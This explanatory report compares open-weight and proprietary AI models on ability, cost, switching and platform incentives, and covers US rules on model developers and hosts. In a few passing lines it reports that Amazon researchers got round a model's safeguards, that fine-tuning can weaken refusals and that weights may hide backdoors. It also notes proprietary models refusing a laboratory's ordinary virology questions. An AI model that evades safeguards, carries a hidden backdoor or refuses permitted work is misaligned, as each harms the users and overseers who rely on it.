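In early December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best proprietary ones on a broad measure of ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates this gap using the Progress Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis uses to put models from different years on one scale. For each open-weight model, Raschka looked for the first publicly available proprietary model that had scored at least as high.

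On 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the top model overall, Fable 5.2, scored 368. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grows daily until a better open-weight model comes out. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, a level that Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier.

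Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that open-weight models have lagged proprietary ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The average gap on its index was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

How far open-weight models lag behind proprietary ones depends on the task. The lag is six to seven months in cybersecurity, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. An undated analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. This may be because model developers can tune their models to public tests. If so, the lag could also be longer on an application developer's own tasks, which no model developer has seen, than in public rankings.

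Closed models had their clearest lead in professional work and long documents when Mozilla compared the two kinds in September. Fable 5 was 92 Elo points ahead of Kimi K3 on GDPval-AA v2, a test of professional knowledge work. Elo ratings come from chess, and on the usual scale a lead of 92 points means winning about 63% of comparisons:

1 ÷ (1 + 10<sup>−92/400</sup>) ≈ 0.63

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% on a test of finding several facts hidden in a million tokens of text, while the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41%. The difference would matter a lot to a law firm searching thousands of pages of evidence.

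The models were closer in programming. Kimi K3 scored 88.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, against 88.8 for OpenAI's Sol, and debuted in first place in a ranking of website code. It trailed Fable 5 by 81.2 to 86.6 on FrontierSWE, a test of real software repairs. Vendors ran most of these tests themselves. Both Moonshot and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

Many jobs don't need the best model available. Dheeraj Pandey, who runs the business software company DevRev, told Gillin that open-weight models were almost as accurate as frontier ones on his company's benchmark of office tasks. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will win a growing share of repetitive automation, while closed developers could pull ahead in areas where they can train on feedback from their own users.

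### A cost example

Suppose a company uses 2 billion tokens of input and 400 million tokens of output a month. Amazon launched Ergo at the start of December 2026 at $1 per million tokens of input and $3 per million of output on Bedrock, so the company would pay:

2,000 × $1 + 400 × $3 = $3,200 a month

The example assumes that the proprietary model's price is 5.6 times as high. *Open models cost a fifth of closed ones* (2026), an automated analysis from The Stochastic Parrot, found this median gap between the list prices of 206 closed and 152 open-weight models on OpenRouter in November. The margin of error runs from 3.75 to 9.05 times, which would put the proprietary model's bill between $12,000 and about $29,000.

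The company could also run Ergo itself. The model's 1.1 trillion parameters take up 1,100 GB at 8 bits each. Ergo should fit on the server that Hyperstack rented out at an earlier spot price of $64 an hour, because that server held the larger Kimi K3.

| Option | Price | Monthly cost | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical proprietary model | $5.60 per million input, $16.80 per million output | $17,920 | $7.47 |
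| Ergo on Bedrock | $1 per million input, $3 per million output | $3,200 | $1.33 |
| Ergo on a rented server | $64 an hour for 30 days | $46,080 | $19.20 |

The server costs the same however much the company uses it, so self-hosting gets cheaper per token as traffic grows. The volume at which it starts to save money is:

break-even tokens per month = monthly fixed cost ÷ saving per token

Each million tokens processed on the server saves $7.47 compared with the proprietary model, so the server breaks even at about 6.2 billion tokens a month, or 2.6 times the company's traffic. Compared with Ergo on Bedrock, the saving is only $1.33 and the break-even point is about 34.6 billion tokens a month, more than 14 times the traffic. To reach that volume, the server would have to process about 13,300 tokens a second continuously. If it couldn't, the company would need a second server, which would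 raise the break-even point.

Self-hosting makes more sense when a small model is good enough. Microsoft charges $7.91 an hour for one H100, which is enough to run Qwen3-32B. That comes to about $5,700 a month, less than a third of the proprietary bill. But smaller models tend to be less capable. Mozilla found in September that the best model that would run on one GPU scored 23 points below the leader on Artificial Analysis's main index, while the best that would run on a single server scored 10 points below. A company that only sorts customer emails may not notice the difference, but it should still compare the cost of self-hosting with what a host charges for the same small model.

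### Costs that the price list leaves out

Staff can add a lot to the cost of self-hosting. If an engineer costs $15,000 a month and spends half their time on the server, the monthly fixed cost rises by $7,500 and the break-even point against Bedrock increases from 34.6 billion to about 40 billion tokens.

Idle hardware adds to the cost of self-hosting. A company whose customers are active only during office hours still pays for its server at night. It also needs enough capacity for its busiest hour, which could mean renting a second server that is mostly idle for the rest of the day. The host of a service that charges by the token bears the cost of idle hardware and spreads it over many customers.

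Caching can make the hosted service cheaper than its list price. A cache keeps text that the host has already processed, so the company doesn't pay full price each time an agent sends the same files. On OpenRouter, an uncached input token costs on average nearly eight times as much as a cached one. If Ergo's prices had the same ratio and 80% of the company's input came from the cache, its bill would fall from $3,200 to about $1,800.

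The average price on OpenRouter fell by 84% between early January and late November 2026, from $0.88 to $0.14 per million tokens. OpenRouter attributes 33% of the fall to caching and 28% to customers moving to cheaper open-weight models, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026). A company that wants to cut its bill would therefore probably do better to check its caching before changing models.

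A cheap model can also use more tokens or fail more often. The useful comparison is:

cost per completed task = average price per token × tokens per attempt ÷ share of attempts that succeed

Suppose the open-weight model costs 5.6 times less per token than the proprietary model but uses twice as many tokens per attempt and succeeds on 70% of attempts rather than 90%. It is then only about 2.2 times cheaper per completed task. An employee may also need a few minutes to notice each failure, and that labour could easily cost more than the tokens.

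Databricks ranks coding models by cost per task, using work from its own engineers. Another company's results could differ because some models do much better with one kind of code than another.

List prices can rise too. DeepSeek increased its output prices by 2.3 to 4.6 times on 16 August, according to Mozilla. When this happens, customers of an open-weight model can look for a cheaper host, while customers of a proprietary model can usually only pay more or switch models.

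### Reasons other than ability and price

Where data must be kept can determine the choice from the start. Open-weight models can run in a company's own building, on a laptop or on a phone. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a phone signal, using a model small enough to fit on the phone. Proprietary models are available in fewer places, though customers can now run Claude in their own data centres on machines that AWS operates.

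Large customers often ask for compliance documents before they buy. These can include a SOC 2 report, in which an auditor describes a provider's security controls, and a contract that meets HIPAA, the US health data law. Some also want a promise that the provider will not keep their data. Mozilla says closed services supply all this by default. A cloud host can often supply similar documents for the open-weight models it runs, but a company that runs the weights itself has to produce its own.

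Open-weight models allow much more customisation than proprietary ones. A broadcaster in New Zealand has built speech models for te reo Māori, a language that Mozilla says has almost no commercial market. Its licence keeps the recordings with the communities that provided them. Developers of proprietary models have little reason to do such work, and their customers can fine-tune only as far as the service allows. However, fine-tuning takes skill, and 18% of the developers in Mozilla's survey named it as a difficulty. It can also weaken a model's refusals, so a company that fine-tunes a model has to test its safety again.

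Developers differ widely in how long they want to keep the same version of a model. According to Cawley's *Teams are moving to new models* (2026), models on Vercel's gateway have a half-life of six weeks, presumably the time it takes for their use to halve. By contrast, Li and colleagues found that some users of a Chinese router were still using Qwen2.5-72B in late 2025, after newer Qwen models had come out. They suggest that these customers had already tested the old version and adjusted their prompts to it, though their data can't show this.

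A medical software company that must show a regulator its product hasn't changed may want to use the same model version for years. It can do this if it downloads the weights, whereas a host could drop the model or change how it runs.

A company also has to consider which safeguards come with the model and which it would have to build. AWS says that customers who download, fine-tune or self-host Ergo are responsible for evaluating and protecting their own deployments. The homework company would need its own filters and somebody to check that they work. Proprietary services usually include more safeguards, but these can interfere with legitimate work. For example, a proprietary model might refuse a virology laboratory's ordinary questions while an open-weight model answers them.

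Open-weight licences vary. Amazon's licence for Ergo is free and lets users run, fine-tune and modify the model if they follow an acceptable-use policy. Gillin warns that some licences restrict commercial use, so a company should read the terms before it builds a product. Customers of a proprietary model accept terms of service, which the provider may be able to change later.

Some customers also care where a model comes from. 凤凰网科技 reports that seven of the ten open-weight developers with the most traffic on OpenRouter are in China, and that together they account for 83% of the platform's open-weight tokens. Peter DeSantis, who runs Amazon's work on AI models and chips, said customers had asked for competitive American open-weight models because they worried about security, regulation and continuity of supply. He was launching such a model at the time, so he had an interest in saying this.

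Running a Chinese model on an American host keeps prompts away from the model's developer, but it doesn't protect the customer if a government restricts the model or if training has given it an undetected bias. A customer who insists on an American open-weight model gives up about three more months of progress, according to Raschka's figures.

### What a shared interface makes easy to switch

Vercel's *AI Gateway production index* reports that high-volume applications on its gateway use more than 30 models on average. A shared interface helps explain this, because it lets developers try another model by changing a name in the code.

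The interface may not be fully compatible. Li and colleagues describe services that accept requests in the standard format but return the wrong error code, ignore some settings or rename fields in their replies. An application may work well until a request fails, then misinterpret the error and not retry.

Prompts are harder to move between models. A company may spend months finding instructions that make one model write short, polite answers, then find that another model follows them too literally. It then has to rewrite the prompts and test them again. Without a set of test questions, it can't easily tell whether the new model is better or worse, and may find out from customer feedback.

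Tool use can go wrong in more serious ways. Suppose an agent can look up an order and issue a refund. One model might always check the order first, while another, given the same instructions, sometimes issues the refund without checking. Both send correctly formatted commands, so the interface doesn't flag the error. Developers have to test the whole sequence of actions, including what the agent does when a tool fails.

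Fine-tuning doesn't transfer either. The company can keep its training examples, but it has to train the new model on them and check the results. Even a temporary switch costs money, because the new host has none of the old one's cached text. If an agent changed hosts mid-task, the company would pay full price for the new host to read all 86,200 tokens of an average request.

In the cost example, moving from the proprietary model to Ergo on Bedrock would save $14,720 a month. If rewriting the prompts and testing the application cost $20,000, the company would recover the money in about six weeks. The half-life of a model on Vercel's gateway is also about six weeks, so a company that switched to every new release could spend most of its savings on switching. Later moves should cost less because the company can reuse its tests.

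### A way to decide

A company could choose a model as follows:

1. List the requirements that a model has to meet, such as where the data may go, which compliance papers customers expect and what the licence must allow. Remove every model that fails one of them.
2. Collect perhaps 100 or 200 real tasks, including difficult ones and some that the model should refuse. Decide in advance what counts as a good result.
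3. Run the tasks on several open-weight and proprietary models, through the hosts that the company would actually use and with its own prompts, tools and filters.
4. Work out the cost per completed task, including retries and the time staff spend checking.
5. Choose the cheapest model that does well enough. Use a hosted service unless the company needs to control the weights or its traffic is well above the break-even point.
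6. Keep the tests, and repeat them when the model changes, the price rises or a promising new model comes out.

The fifth step can have a different answer for each kind of task. A company might use a small open-weight model to sort emails and a proprietary one to review contracts. It can also send every task to the cheap model first and pass on only those that fail a check. Li and colleagues cite FrugalGPT, an early system of this kind. If the company in the cost example tried Ergo first and sent 20% of its work on to the proprietary model, it would pay:

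$3,200 + 0.2 × $17,920 = $6,784 a month

This is 62% less than the cost of using the proprietary model for everything. The company saves money as long as it passes less than about 82% of the work to the proprietary model, but it needs a good way to check the output. Software can run a program's tests, but judging an essay may require a person or another model.

Another approach is to have a router choose the model before the task starts, which avoids paying twice. Databricks sells a feature that does this for coding. The router may mistake a hard task for an easy one, so a company still needs to check some of the answers.

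The homework company could combine the two approaches. It could send most questions to Gemma 4 31B, use a calculator to check the arithmetic, and pass any wrong answers to a stronger model. Long essays could go straight to the stronger model, since a calculator can't check them.

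## Do platforms steer developers towards particular models?

Platforms can make some models easier to find, faster or cheaper than others, and many have a financial reason to do so. Amazon, for example, has given its own open-weight model, Ergo, a faster mode that it has promised for other models but not yet delivered. It is much harder to show that such treatment changes what developers choose, or that a platform intends it to hurt a competitor.

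### How a platform can favour a model

A platform can favour one model without removing the others from its catalogue:

| Method | How it could favour a model | What would show it | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogue order | Customers see the favoured model first | Choices change when the order changes | Microsoft's leaderboards give priority to models it sells directly, which doesn't show that customers follow them |
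| Defaults | Applications use the favoured model or host unless a developer changes the setting | Most customers keep the default, whatever it is | OpenRouter describes its default, but the share of customers who keep it is a matter of guesswork |
| Automatic routing | The router sends work to the favoured model or host when another is better value | The router's mistakes tend to benefit the same company | OpenRouter names the factors it considers, which doesn't rule out bias in how it weighs them |
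| Credits and discounts | Customers pay less for the favoured model, or can spend free credit only on it | Contracts or invoices with different terms for different models | Large customers' contracts are usually private |
| Early features | The favoured model gets new tools or a listing first | Rivals' models wait longer without a technical reason | Ergo was on Bedrock at launch, while Kimi K3 took about eight weeks, perhaps for technical or contractual reasons |
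| Speed on the host's own chips | The favoured model answers faster | Rivals' models wait longer for the same chips, or get less capacity | Amazon started with Ergo, as Millward reports |
| Retirement dates | The host drops a rival's model while many customers still use it | Rivals' models have shorter lives than the host's own at similar levels of use | AWS publishes dates for individual models, but a date alone doesn't show a motive |

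The best evidence on whether catalogue order affects developers' choices would come from an experiment. Suppose AWS showed Ergo first to half of its new customers, chosen at random, and Kimi K3 first to the rest. If 30% of the first group and 20% of the second picked Ergo, the order would explain the ten-point difference. Only AWS could run this test. Outsiders who see that the top-listed model is also the most popular can't tell whether its position caused its popularity or the reverse.

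Defaults may matter more than order, because a developer who accepts a default might never look at the alternatives. A user in rvz's *OpenRouter is joining Stripe*, a discussion on the forum Hacker News, guessed that 99% of the applications connected to OpenRouter never change its default routing. OpenRouter presumably has the real figure.

If most customers keep the default, a small change to a router's formula could move a lot of traffic. Suppose a job costs $1.00 at one host and $0.97 at another. If the formula included a hidden 5% discount for the first host, the router would count its price as $0.95 and rank it first. Customers sent there would still pay $1.00, about 3% more than at the second host, and their bills wouldn't show why. To detect this, a tester would need to send many requests and compare the router's choices with each host's price and performance at the time.

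Ergo's faster mode, Turbo, runs on Amazon's new Trainium3SR chip paired with its Trainium3. According to Millward, AWS says Turbo produces 2,200 tokens a second, compared with more than 400 on the standard service. At those speeds, an agent would write fifty 3,000-token answers in just over a minute instead of about six.

Turbo is in limited preview, and AWS has not announced a price. Amazon's Peter DeSantis said the company would adapt other models, including its partners', to the chip. Amazon had to start with some model, and its engineers presumably know its own models best. How long partners have to wait and how much capacity they get will be better evidence of favouritism than the launch.

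### What the cloud companies gain

Amazon earns money whichever model a customer picks on Bedrock, but the amount may differ. In a hypothetical example, a customer spends $100 on a model and the computing costs Amazon $60. If Amazon owes an outside developer $25, it keeps $15. If Amazon developed the model itself, it keeps $40, although it also has to recover the cost of training. Any payment to an outside developer gives a host some reason to prefer its own model.

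Amazon also benefits when customers choose Claude, because it has invested in Anthropic. Caixin's *亚马逊发布1.1万亿参数开源模型 称比Kimi K3更有性价比* (2026) reports that Amazon's earlier proprietary models had only modest success, and that competition among open models pushed it to publish Ergo's weights. The headline reports Amazon's claim that Ergo is better value than Kimi K3, which Amazon also sells. But DeSantis acknowledged that Ergo is "not quite as good as the latest-generation closed-weight models", several of which are also on Bedrock.

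Microsoft has a stake in OpenAI and Google has one in Anthropic. Both companies also train their own models and sell models from rivals.

### How Moonshot earns money from a free model

Anyone can download Kimi K3 for free, but some cloud companies that list it share the revenue with Moonshot based on how much customers use it, according to TMTPost's *亚马逊官宣接入Kimi K3，Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地*. TMTPost describes this as the first time a Chinese developer has supplied the three largest cloud companies on such terms, and says Alibaba's cloud has a similar agreement. The article names no source for the terms and gives no percentages.

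A host might agree to pay because some open-weight licences require large commercial users to make a separate agreement. It may also want the weights early, or the developer's help in running them, as DigitalOcean had with Kimi K3.

If Moonshot's share is 20% and a cloud company sells $10 million of Kimi K3 in a month, Moonshot receives $2 million without providing any of the computing. Without an agreement, it would receive nothing from those sales.

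This changes the financial case for publishing weights. A developer that publishes them loses some customers to other hosts, and it may also give up money it could have made by licensing a closed model to the clouds, as Anthropic does with Claude. If *L* is the monthly profit it gives up, *H* is the monthly sales of the hosts that share revenue and *s* is the developer's share, publishing pays for itself when:

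*s* × *H* > *L*

If *L* is $3 million and *s* is 20%, those hosts have to sell more than $15 million of the model a month. If they share nothing, the left side is zero, and the developer needs another reason to publish, such as building a reputation.

Revenue sharing therefore makes open releases easier to afford, but it could also make them less open. Moonshot earns nothing from a company that runs Kimi K3 on its own machines, or from a host that has no agreement with it. A developer that depends on shared revenue has a reason to write a stricter licence that requires more hosts to pay. Cloud providers have a reason to promote models on which they owe nothing, including open-weight models with permissive licences.

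### Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced on 3 September 2026 that the company would buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. The deal has not closed, and on 4 December Nvidia was still aiming for the first half of 2027, if regulators approve, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). About $11.9 billion would go to Hugging Face's shareholders and up to $1 billion to a staff retention scheme. Huang left his post for a few weeks in November, but Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said this had not stopped the plan.

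Nvidia benefits when people use open-weight models, because those who download them usually run them on its GPUs (Fortune, 2026). Several large AI companies are building their own chips, so a wide choice of open models helps Nvidia keep customers. Nvidia therefore has good reason to keep Hugging Face open to every model developer, but less reason to help people run those models on AMD's chips.

Nvidia also competes with the developers whose models Hugging Face distributes. It has published more than 500 models there and announced another, Nemotron 4 Super, in December, as Martindale (2026) reported in *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington, including Nemotron 4 Super*.

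Hugging Face's ownership has been more mixed until now. Its investors in 2023 included Google, Amazon, AMD and Intel as well as Nvidia, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia closes in on $12.9 billion Hugging Face acquisition* (2026). In late 2025 it reportedly turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia.

In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026), Huang promised that Hugging Face would support models from every developer and that users would choose their own clouds, hosts and chips. He also promised that nobody would need Nvidia's hardware to build on the site or deploy models through it. *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026), a page on Inside the Suits, a small site that tracks executives' promises, notes that Nvidia's filing with the US securities regulator includes three other promises but not this last one. The promises in the filing probably carry more weight, because a company can face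 legal trouble for misleading investors in such a document.

All these promises concern what users will be able to do. Huang made none about which models appear first in search results, how the site compiles its lists of popular models, or which host it suggests by default. Jon Peddie Research, which follows the graphics-chip industry, thinks the key question is whether running models on Nvidia's chips becomes "the default nobody bothers avoiding". That could happen even if Hugging Face kept every promise.

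Hugging Face already benefits from a default in its own software library. *NVIDIA acquires Hugging Face*, a post on noze's company blog, points out that the library has the site's address written into it as the place to fetch models. Programs that use the library go there unless a developer changes the setting.

Naveen Chhabra, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Axios that Nvidia would also see which models and datasets were becoming popular weeks before the technology press did (*Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal*, 2026). Nvidia could use this information to prepare its chips for a promising model or to decide which kind of model to build next.

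Outsiders could check for some kinds of favouritism after the deal closes. Hugging Face shows how many users like each model, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B ranked first by likes in September, EconoTimes reports. If Nvidia's models rose in search results without getting more likes or downloads, that would be suspicious. Inside the Suits suggests checking a year after closing whether people can still upload, download and run models built for AMD's or Intel's chips on equal terms.

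### Stripe's purchase of OpenRouter

Stripe announced its agreement to buy OpenRouter on 19 August 2026. The companies did not disclose the price, which news reports put at between $7 billion and just over $8 billion. OpenRouter expected the deal to close "in the coming weeks", so it has probably closed by now, though this can't be confirmed from the announcements. In November, Gillin described OpenRouter as already sold, but he also wrote, incorrectly, that Nvidia had paid for Hugging Face.

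Stripe doesn't sell a competing foundation model, so it has less reason than Amazon to favour a particular developer, but it does have an interest in how much customers spend. OpenRouter charges a percentage on top of the model's cost, according to Axios' *What's behind Stripe's OpenRouter move* (2026). If the fee were 5%, the company in the earlier cost example would pay OpenRouter $896 a month with the proprietary model and $160 with Ergo, so OpenRouter would earn more if it steered the company to the proprietary model.

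It would also risk losing customers who came to it to save money. Ramp, which helps companies manage their spending, launched a competing router on the day Stripe announced its acquisition of OpenRouter, according to Forrester's *Stripe Is Acquiring OpenRouter To Control The AI Consumption Layer* (2026). OpenRouter promises to treat every model equally and to route requests according to "what's best for you, the user". That leaves room for judgement, because one user may want the cheapest host and another the fastest.

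Forrester expects Stripe's deal to acquire OpenRouter to let Stripe see which models customers use, for what work and at what cost. An analyst quoted in Channel Insider's *Stripe Agrees to Acquire OpenRouter in Reported $7.5B Deal* thinks it could give Stripe "some degree of power" over model developers and cloud companies. One source of that power is OpenRouter's public ranking of models by use, which The State of AI, a commentary site, calls the industry's scoreboard. If developers pick models from the top of the ranking, the extra use keeps those models there. OpenRouter's default routing has much less influence on the ranking than a service that also picked the model would, because it only picks a host for a model the developer has already named.

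### What limits a platform's power

Amazon's history is some of the best evidence that steering has limits. It has released its own models since 2023 and controls the catalogue where it sells them, yet Caixin describes their performance as unremarkable. Controlling the catalogue was not enough to make them popular, though Amazon may not have promoted them hard, and they might have done even worse elsewhere.

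A shared catalogue also makes it easier for developers to switch models. Hosts compete for customers and earn money whichever model a customer chooses. Albergotti (2026), in *Stripe agrees to acquire OpenRouter for $8 billion*, suggests that routing could become a commodity, bought mainly on price because sellers offer much the same thing. Routers would then have little power to favour anyone.

Open weights give customers another way to leave a supplier. According to SiliconANGLE, Nvidia's Justin Boitano told reporters that models from Hugging Face run on open software that already supports competing chips. Delangue said, "Everyone can fork our open source if they're not happy about it," meaning that they can copy the code and develop a separate version. But a new hub would also need Hugging Face's millions of models and the people who use them.

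A company that leaves Bedrock can take Ergo's weights with it but may not get the same speed elsewhere. If it has designed a product around 2,200 tokens a second, an ordinary GPU server may be too slow. Small disadvantages can also last because they aren't worth fixing. If a biased default costs a company $50 a month and changing hosts takes $2,000 of an engineer's time, the change takes 40 months to pay for itself.

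Nvidia also has a commercial reason not to steer developers towards particular models. Michael Monaghan, an investor quoted by Axios, argues that Hugging Face has to remain neutral to keep its developers. If they left, Nvidia would have spent nearly $13 billion on a much less useful site.

### What competition authorities are asking

The US Justice Department is looking into whether the Hugging Face deal would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use the site to hurt rivals, according to a Reuters report summarised by Stan (2026) in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. Reuters relied on two unnamed people. CNBC separately confirmed the inquiry but not the specific questions, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026).

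These questions are not findings, and the department declined to comment. It has also spent years investigating Nvidia's deals, its stakes in other companies and whether Nvidia pressures chip buyers. In September it was reportedly examining whether Nvidia had structured a $20 billion agreement with the chip company Groq to avoid a merger review. Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its top executives instead of buying the company. France has its own antitrust investigation into Nvidia.

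In a deal like this, competition authorities usually ask whether the buyer could disadvantage its rivals and whether it would profit from doing so. Nvidia would profit if more people ran models on its chips. Its ability to use Hugging Face to achieve this depends on how many developers would notice a change in rankings or defaults, and how many of those would switch to another site.

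## What do governments require of model developers and hosts?

Governments generally require much more of the companies that develop AI models than of the companies that host them. In the European Union, the developer of a general-purpose model has legal duties, but a cloud company that offers the same model unchanged has few. The main federal measures in the United States are voluntary, although officials used export controls in June 2026 to restrict two proprietary models. China puts most duties on whoever offers an AI service to the public, which may be the model's developer, a host or an application developer.

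### The US testing framework

President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on 2 June 2026, about two months after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. The White House text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, orders a classified test of AI models' cybersecurity capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

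The order also gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under it, a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model it is building is covered
- give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners"
- help the government choose those partners

The order doesn't mention open-weight models or hosts, but it says this part doesn't authorise a mandatory licence for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of a model, and "distribution" would presumably include hosting. According to Just Security, a legal publication, the administration couldn't lawfully have required licences, because the order doesn't rely on any existing statute that would allow it.

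The government has not published the framework, so the public knows its contents only through press reports. A White House official said the framework was complete by the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials showed it to selected companies on 4 August. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either. During the review, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, log who uses it and limit its own employees' access.

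Companies that weren't invited to the meetings don't know what the White House AI framework says. In September, a coalition asked the president to publish it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that it was still unpublished on 13 October.

### Why open-weight models are exempt

The exemption for open-weight models appears only in the reports about the framework. According to Axios, the framework excludes these models and states that nothing in it should be read as restricting them after release. The exemption may not last. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that officials told companies at the August meeting they were considering adding open-weight models. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a summary of American reports by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, says that exempt models might face review later if their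 abilities improved sharply.

The text is secret, so outsiders have had to guess at the reasons. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy points out that the framework depends on companies cooperating before release, so it was "never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models. That doesn't explain why the framework also leaves out American models such as Amazon's Ergo. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks the administration fears a few closed AI companies dominating the market more than it fears Chinese competition. Both spoke to Axios, whose *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) also quotes a former White House adviser who thinks the exemption could help Chinese developers.

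A more serious objection is that the exemption covers the models that nobody can recall after release, so testing can prevent a harmful release only if it happens beforehand.

Supporters of the exemption could reply that open-weight models are usually months behind proprietary models, so the government might already have examined one of similar ability. But officials would learn little from that examination about how an open-weight model behaves once somebody has removed its safeguards. The gap can also shrink, as it did when Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro.

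### How officials limited Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to stop foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic turned both models off for everyone, presumably because it couldn't check each user's nationality. Fable 5 disappeared from Bedrock, Foundry and GitHub Copilot at once, according to The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (2026).

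The government did not publish the directive. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* suggests that the directive most likely relied on a 2018 export-control law. This law lets the department privately inform a company by letter that it needs a licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such letters to chip companies about particular Chinese customers, but never one that covered all foreign nationals everywhere. The law firm Greenberg Traurig also describes the directive as the first known use of export controls of its kind.

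Amazon, which hosts Fable 5 and is an investor in Anthropic, helped to prompt the June order. Anthropic said the government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way round the model's safeguards, according to MLex (2026), a regulatory news service. The order did not require Amazon to test the model or report what it found, and Amazon lost a product it was selling as a result of the order. Cybersecurity News (2026) reports that the department withdrew the restrictions in a letter dated 30 June, 18 days after imposing them.

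The same method would work badly on an open-weight model, because American export rules generally don't cover software and technology that a developer has already published for anyone to use.

The government also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. The request came from the White House offices for cybersecurity and science policy, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed to start with a small group of partners and told the government who they were, but said it did not want this to become the "long-term default", Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI made the model generally available about two weeks later.

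Critics say these events amount to a licensing system. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that OpenAI could hardly treat the request as optional after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached much the same conclusion in June. The White House denies it. An official told Axios that "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release a model, according to *Scoop* (2026), a July report.

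The official is right about the text of the order. But the Anthropic directive was compulsory, and a company that has seen a competitor lose its best product for 18 days has a strong reason to agree to a government request. The claim that the government now approves every release is harder to support, because the evidence is two cases within a month, both before the framework was finished.

So far, governments have put this pressure on the developers of proprietary models. It has affected hosts only when they lost a model, and it has mostly not affected American open-weight developers.

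### The White House accord

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, on 29 September 2026. They were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. According to Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, the accord asks each company to:

- build internal controls that track dangerous abilities, check whether models meet safety requirements and block cyberattacks
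- put a dedicated team in charge of those controls
- hire an outside auditor to check that the controls work
- have an independent committee of its board oversee the team and review the auditor's reports

Deutscher notes that the companies already did several of these things. The accord originally had no deadlines, but in December the companies agreed to form the teams, hire the auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by the end of the year. They also agreed to have minimum standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027, but they only "aim" to have the board committees meet by then, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies have set no date for the auditors to finish their work.

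Amazon and Microsoft, which run two of the three largest cloud catalogues, did not sign. Google did, but the commitments cover companies' own models, not the hundreds of models from other developers that Google offers. An auditor could rate Google's work on Gemini highly without examining how Google chose the other models in Model Garden.

Nvidia and Meta have released open-weight models, and nothing in the published accounts exempts such models from the accord. An auditor of an open-weight model would need to focus on what the developer did before release.

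### Binding American rules

Federal law requires online services, including model hosts, to report any apparent child sexual abuse material they learn of to a national clearing house, but not to search for it. This duty is one reason AWS treats such material differently from other misuse. Because the duty depends on what the service knows, a host that keeps no prompts has less to report.

States require more of developers. California's frontier AI law, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. A bill in Congress would have suspended conflicting state laws for three years, but it has stalled, according to the training company Enterprise DNA (2026), which counts 14 sets of state AI rules.

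### American limits on Chinese models

The administration has considered several ways to restrict Chinese models, and some would apply directly to hosts. According to Axios, in 2025 it considered an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any resulting breaches. AWS would have had to guarantee the security of Kimi K3, a model it didn't train. Most hosts would probably have dropped such models, because nobody can guarantee that a model's weights contain no hidden backdoor.

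Officials also considered an advisory to discourage the use of Chinese models, restrictions based on supply-chain security, and the Entity List, which names foreign companies that Americans may not supply without a licence. Axios says a listing would effectively cut off American access, but this seems too strong for open weights, because the list mainly restricts what Americans send to a company, not what they download from it. The Commerce Department listed Z.AI under its Chinese name, Zhipu, in January 2025, but AWS still added Z.AI's GLM 4.7 to Bedrock in February 2026. A listing would make it harder for a host to work with a developer in the way DigitalOcean worked with Moonshot to launch Kimi K3.

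None of these options seems to have become a general limit on hosting by early December 2026. AWS listed Kimi K3 in September, after the August framework left out Chinese models.

### What the EU requires of developers

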